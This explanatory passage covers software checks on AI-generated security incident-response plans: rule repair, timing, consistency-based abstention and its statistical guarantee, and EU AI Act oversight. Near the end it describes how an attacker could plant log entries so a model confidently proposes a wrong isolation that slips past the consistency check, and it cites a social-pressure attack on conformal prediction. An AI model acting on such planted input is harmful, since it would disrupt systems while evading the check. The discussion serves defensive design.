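- **Mandatory actions.** If the logs show a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the machine, the plan must isolate the machine. The program adds the isolation if it is missing.
- **Order.** Staff must collect evidence before they restore a machine, because restoring it may destroy the evidence. The program adds the missing step.
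- **Approval.** Restoring and isolating a machine each have a rule that requires approval. The program removes either action if there is no approval on record.

Suppose a model proposes only to restore the machine. The program finds no missing mandatory action, so it checks the order of steps. It adds evidence collection before the restoration and records a violation. It then finds no approval for the restoration, removes it and records a second violation. The analyst receives a plan with one step, collecting the evidence. If the program had checked for approval before order, it would have removed the restoration, the order rule would not have applied, and the plan would have been empty.

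Putting the rules in the prompt had opposite effects on the two models. The table gives the share of plans that broke at least one rule before the program repaired them.

| Model | Without the rules in the prompt | With the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Barbieri and colleagues didn't test why. Perhaps a text that mentioned restoring machines made Claude more likely to suggest it. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume that a model will follow a rule just because the rule is in its instructions.

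The models could only list actions, not mark them as awaiting approval. Listing a restoration for the analyst to consider therefore broke a rule, even though considering proposals is the analyst's job. The program also has a setting that keeps such actions and refers them to a person, which would have given analysts 466 more decisions across the 800 plans.

In the main test, the program removed those 466 unapproved actions, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. It never removed an action that the analysts had taken in the same incident. This is weak evidence that the check has no drawbacks, because the result was almost inevitable. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so removing restorations couldn't lose any of their actions, and they hadn't made the 35 isolations either. The analysts broke no rules, but Barbieri and colleagues inferred approval from the recorded tasks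 rather than from approval logs.

A plan can also follow every rule and still be wrong. The program checks whether someone has approved isolating a machine, not whether an attacker has reached it. Analysts had reset administrator passwords in most of the incidents, but the models' plans left out about two thirds of those resets. No rule required a reset, so the program didn't add any.

Two of the four rules never took effect, because none of the 200 incidents contained the reverse shell that makes isolation mandatory and no plan called for restoration without first collecting evidence. The main results therefore concern only approval. The program can apply the other types of rule, since 17 of 18 rules took effect in a separate test with 14 actions.

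A reverse shell would also have exposed a conflict between two rules. As Barbieri and colleagues describe the program, it would first add the mandatory isolation and then remove it unless someone had already approved it. The plan would comply with the policy, but the attacker would still have access to the machine. To isolate the machine at once, the team would have to exempt reverse shells from approval. The team would still have to choose between speed and prior approval, but it could do so while writing the rules, before an attack.

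### How long a software check takes

Software can test a proposal in a fraction of a second. In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) timed a prototype on a case much like the stolen-password one, in which an attacker uses a finance analyst's password to log in to a workstation and then tries to reach a database server that the analyst has never used. The prototype took about 506 milliseconds to recommend isolating the workstation. The language model took 480 of those milliseconds to suggest explanations for the alert, and the software check took eight. Even the fastest breakout, at 27 seconds, would leave time for thousands of such checks.

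The check compared each explanation with a map of the network and its users' permissions. It accepted the explanation that someone was misusing the password, because the map showed a route from the workstation to the server. It rejected a harmless misconfiguration, because the map showed no service or scheduled task linked to the analyst's account. That was correct in this scenario, but the check would also reject an innocent explanation that was true but missing from the map. A search of the company's bookings would fail in the same way if the employee in her hotel had booked the trip herself.

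The prototype then gave each possible response a score:

0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact.

Isolating the workstation had a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15, for a score of 0.599. Watching without acting scored 0.105. If both values run from 0 to 1, isolation would still score 0.344 at the greatest possible impact, so it would rank above watching even for the company's most important server. Roy and Singh therefore rely on a separate limit on business impact, and plans that exceed it go to an analyst.

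The demonstration used an invented network of 50 nodes and carried out no real actions, so it is better evidence of how fast such checks can be than of how many mistakes they catch.

### Abstaining when predictions disagree

Checks against fixed rules can't show whether an action will help. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes software that looks for signs of uncertainty in a model's output. It uses a small model to propose three possible next actions and predict how many further actions recovery would take after each. If the predictions are close together, the software recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery, and otherwise it abstains.

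The consistency score measures how close the predictions are:

score = exp(−0.9 × *V*),

where *V* is the average squared difference between the predictions and their mean. The score is 1 when all the predictions are equal and falls towards 0 as they spread out. In the experiment, the software abstained unless the score was above 0.9. That is strict. If the model predicts 10, 11 and 12 further actions, *V* is two thirds and the score is 0.55. Even 11, 11 and 12 give only 0.82.

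When the software abstains, it gets feedback on the action it would otherwise have recommended, either from a security expert or from a test on a simulated copy of the system. Such a test might show that isolating the file server would stop the payroll. The software adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model generates new proposals. In the experiment, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action would or wouldn't work.

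Hammar and colleagues call an action "hallucinated" if it doesn't shorten the expected recovery. They collected 100 sets of proposals in which the software would have chosen such an action. To let through at most 5% of bad proposals, they set the threshold at the 96th-lowest score from these sets (101 × 0.95 = 95.95, rounded up). A new bad proposal is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 positions around the 100 old scores, and only five of those positions are above the threshold, so its chance of passing is 5/101, or just under 5%.

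A stricter limit requires more known mistakes. A 5% limit needs at least 19, a 1% limit at least 99, and a 0.1% limit at least 999. Hammar and colleagues had to confirm their examples by hand, so a very strict limit would take a lot of work.

The threshold rule needs new cases to resemble the old ones, but it doesn't need accurate predictions. This is an advantage over the method in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), which never abstained and always chose the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Hammar and colleagues proved that their method avoids a bad action if at least one candidate is good and the model's predictions are very accurate. Suppose the longest expected recovery, both real and predicted, is 12 actions and a good action shortens recovery by at least one. The predicted probabilities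 of the possible outcomes could then differ from the true ones by a total of only about 0.003, on a scale that runs up to 2. The method may work with less accurate predictions, but the proof wouldn't apply.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee limits the share of bad proposals that pass. A team also wants to know what share of the actions it carries out are bad, and that depends on how many proposals were bad to begin with. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, and 5% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones pass. (The rates are invented.)

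| Share of proposals that are bad | Bad ones that pass | Good ones that pass | Share of executed actions that are bad | Share of proposals that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 480 | 2% | 51% |
| 60% | 30 | 240 | 11% | 73% |
| 90% | 45 | 60 | 43% | about 90% |

The guarantee holds in all three rows, and it would hold even if the score were useless. If the software drew its scores at random, 5% of the bad proposals would pass, along with only 5% of the good ones. In the first row, 950 of the 1,000 proposals would then wait, and a fifth of the executed actions would be bad, the same share as with no check.

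Small error rates add up over a whole recovery. If a plan has 12 actions and each independently has a 2% chance of being bad, about 22% of plans contain at least one bad action. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Suppose the model misclassifies an incident and keeps making bad proposals despite the feedback. If each proposal has an independent 5% chance of passing the checks, the chance that at least one passes within eight attempts is about 34%.

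An analyst could check the proposals that wait. In the first row, she would check 510 instead of 1,000, and 37% of them would be bad instead of 20%, which might keep her more alert.

It would also speed up about half of the responses. In the earlier comparison, a response took three minutes without a human check and ten with an analyst on call. If the attack leaves four minutes and the consistency check adds very little time, the software could act in time on the 49% of proposals that pass, but the other 51% would wait for the analyst and be too late.

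Hammar and colleagues tested the method on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. Recovery took an average of 12.0 actions, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. Those models lacked the extra training and the feedback loop, so the difference isn't due to abstaining alone. Better evidence for abstaining comes from a separate test, in which removing that step raised the share of bad actions from 2% to 6%. The software asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

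These results don't show that the method saves time, because the recovery figures count actions rather than minutes. Predicting the results of more candidate actions takes proportionally longer if the software handles them one at a time, but hardly any longer if several processors share the work. Trying an action on a simulated copy of the network could take much longer, and Hammar and colleagues give no timing for it.

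### Attacks unlike the past cases

The guarantee assumes that new mistakes resemble the 100 known ones, but an attacker can choose the model's input. Suppose an attacker plants log entries that link a payment server to the intrusion. The model might then propose isolating the server all three times, with almost identical predictions, so the consistency score would be high even though the action was wrong. If this let half of the bad proposals pass instead of 5%, the share of executed actions that are bad would rise from 2% to 17% in the first row of the table.

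*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports a related guarantee that failed without any attacker. The method lists possible labels for a piece of network traffic, and the list should contain the right label at least 90% of the time. In one test, the researchers set the method up on one dataset and applied it to another. With two of the models, the lists never contained the right label, although the models' first choices were right 77–78% of the time.

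The failure was at least easy to notice without knowing any of the right answers, because between 96% and 100% of the lists were empty. Empty lists should be rare when new cases resemble old ones. A team that sent every case with an empty list to a person would have lost speed but kept the check.

A careful attacker needs to fool the check only once, which would barely change how often it abstains, so the abstention rate wouldn't reveal him. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that uses social pressure to change a model's answers while the question stays the same. One known correction, which gives more weight to past cases whose inputs resemble the new ones, can't help here because the inputs haven't changed.

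Fixed rules are harder to get around with planted evidence. If the payment server is on a list of machines that software may not isolate without approval, planted evidence can't remove it from the list, however consistent the model's predictions are. But the list doesn't protect machines that nobody thought to include. A team could use it for the machines whose loss would be most damaging, and rely on the consistency check for ordinary laptops, where a mistake does less harm.

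### What official guidance and law require

Official guidance doesn't generally require a person to approve each containment action. The voluntary NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues suggests automating some of these actions. Guidance on industrial systems is more cautious, since isolating the wrong controller could stop a pump or a turbine. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to plan for AI system failures.

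The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risk, autonomy and setting. A system that acts before a person reviews its decision could therefore comply if a person can step in effectively.

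The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require similar confirmation for every high-risk system.

Many SOC tools may not count as high-risk. The Act classifies AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent used only to contain attacks on a power company's network would therefore probably not be high-risk for that reason. It might still be high-risk if the company also used it to evaluate employees' behaviour, because the Act lists that kind of monitoring as a high-risk use.
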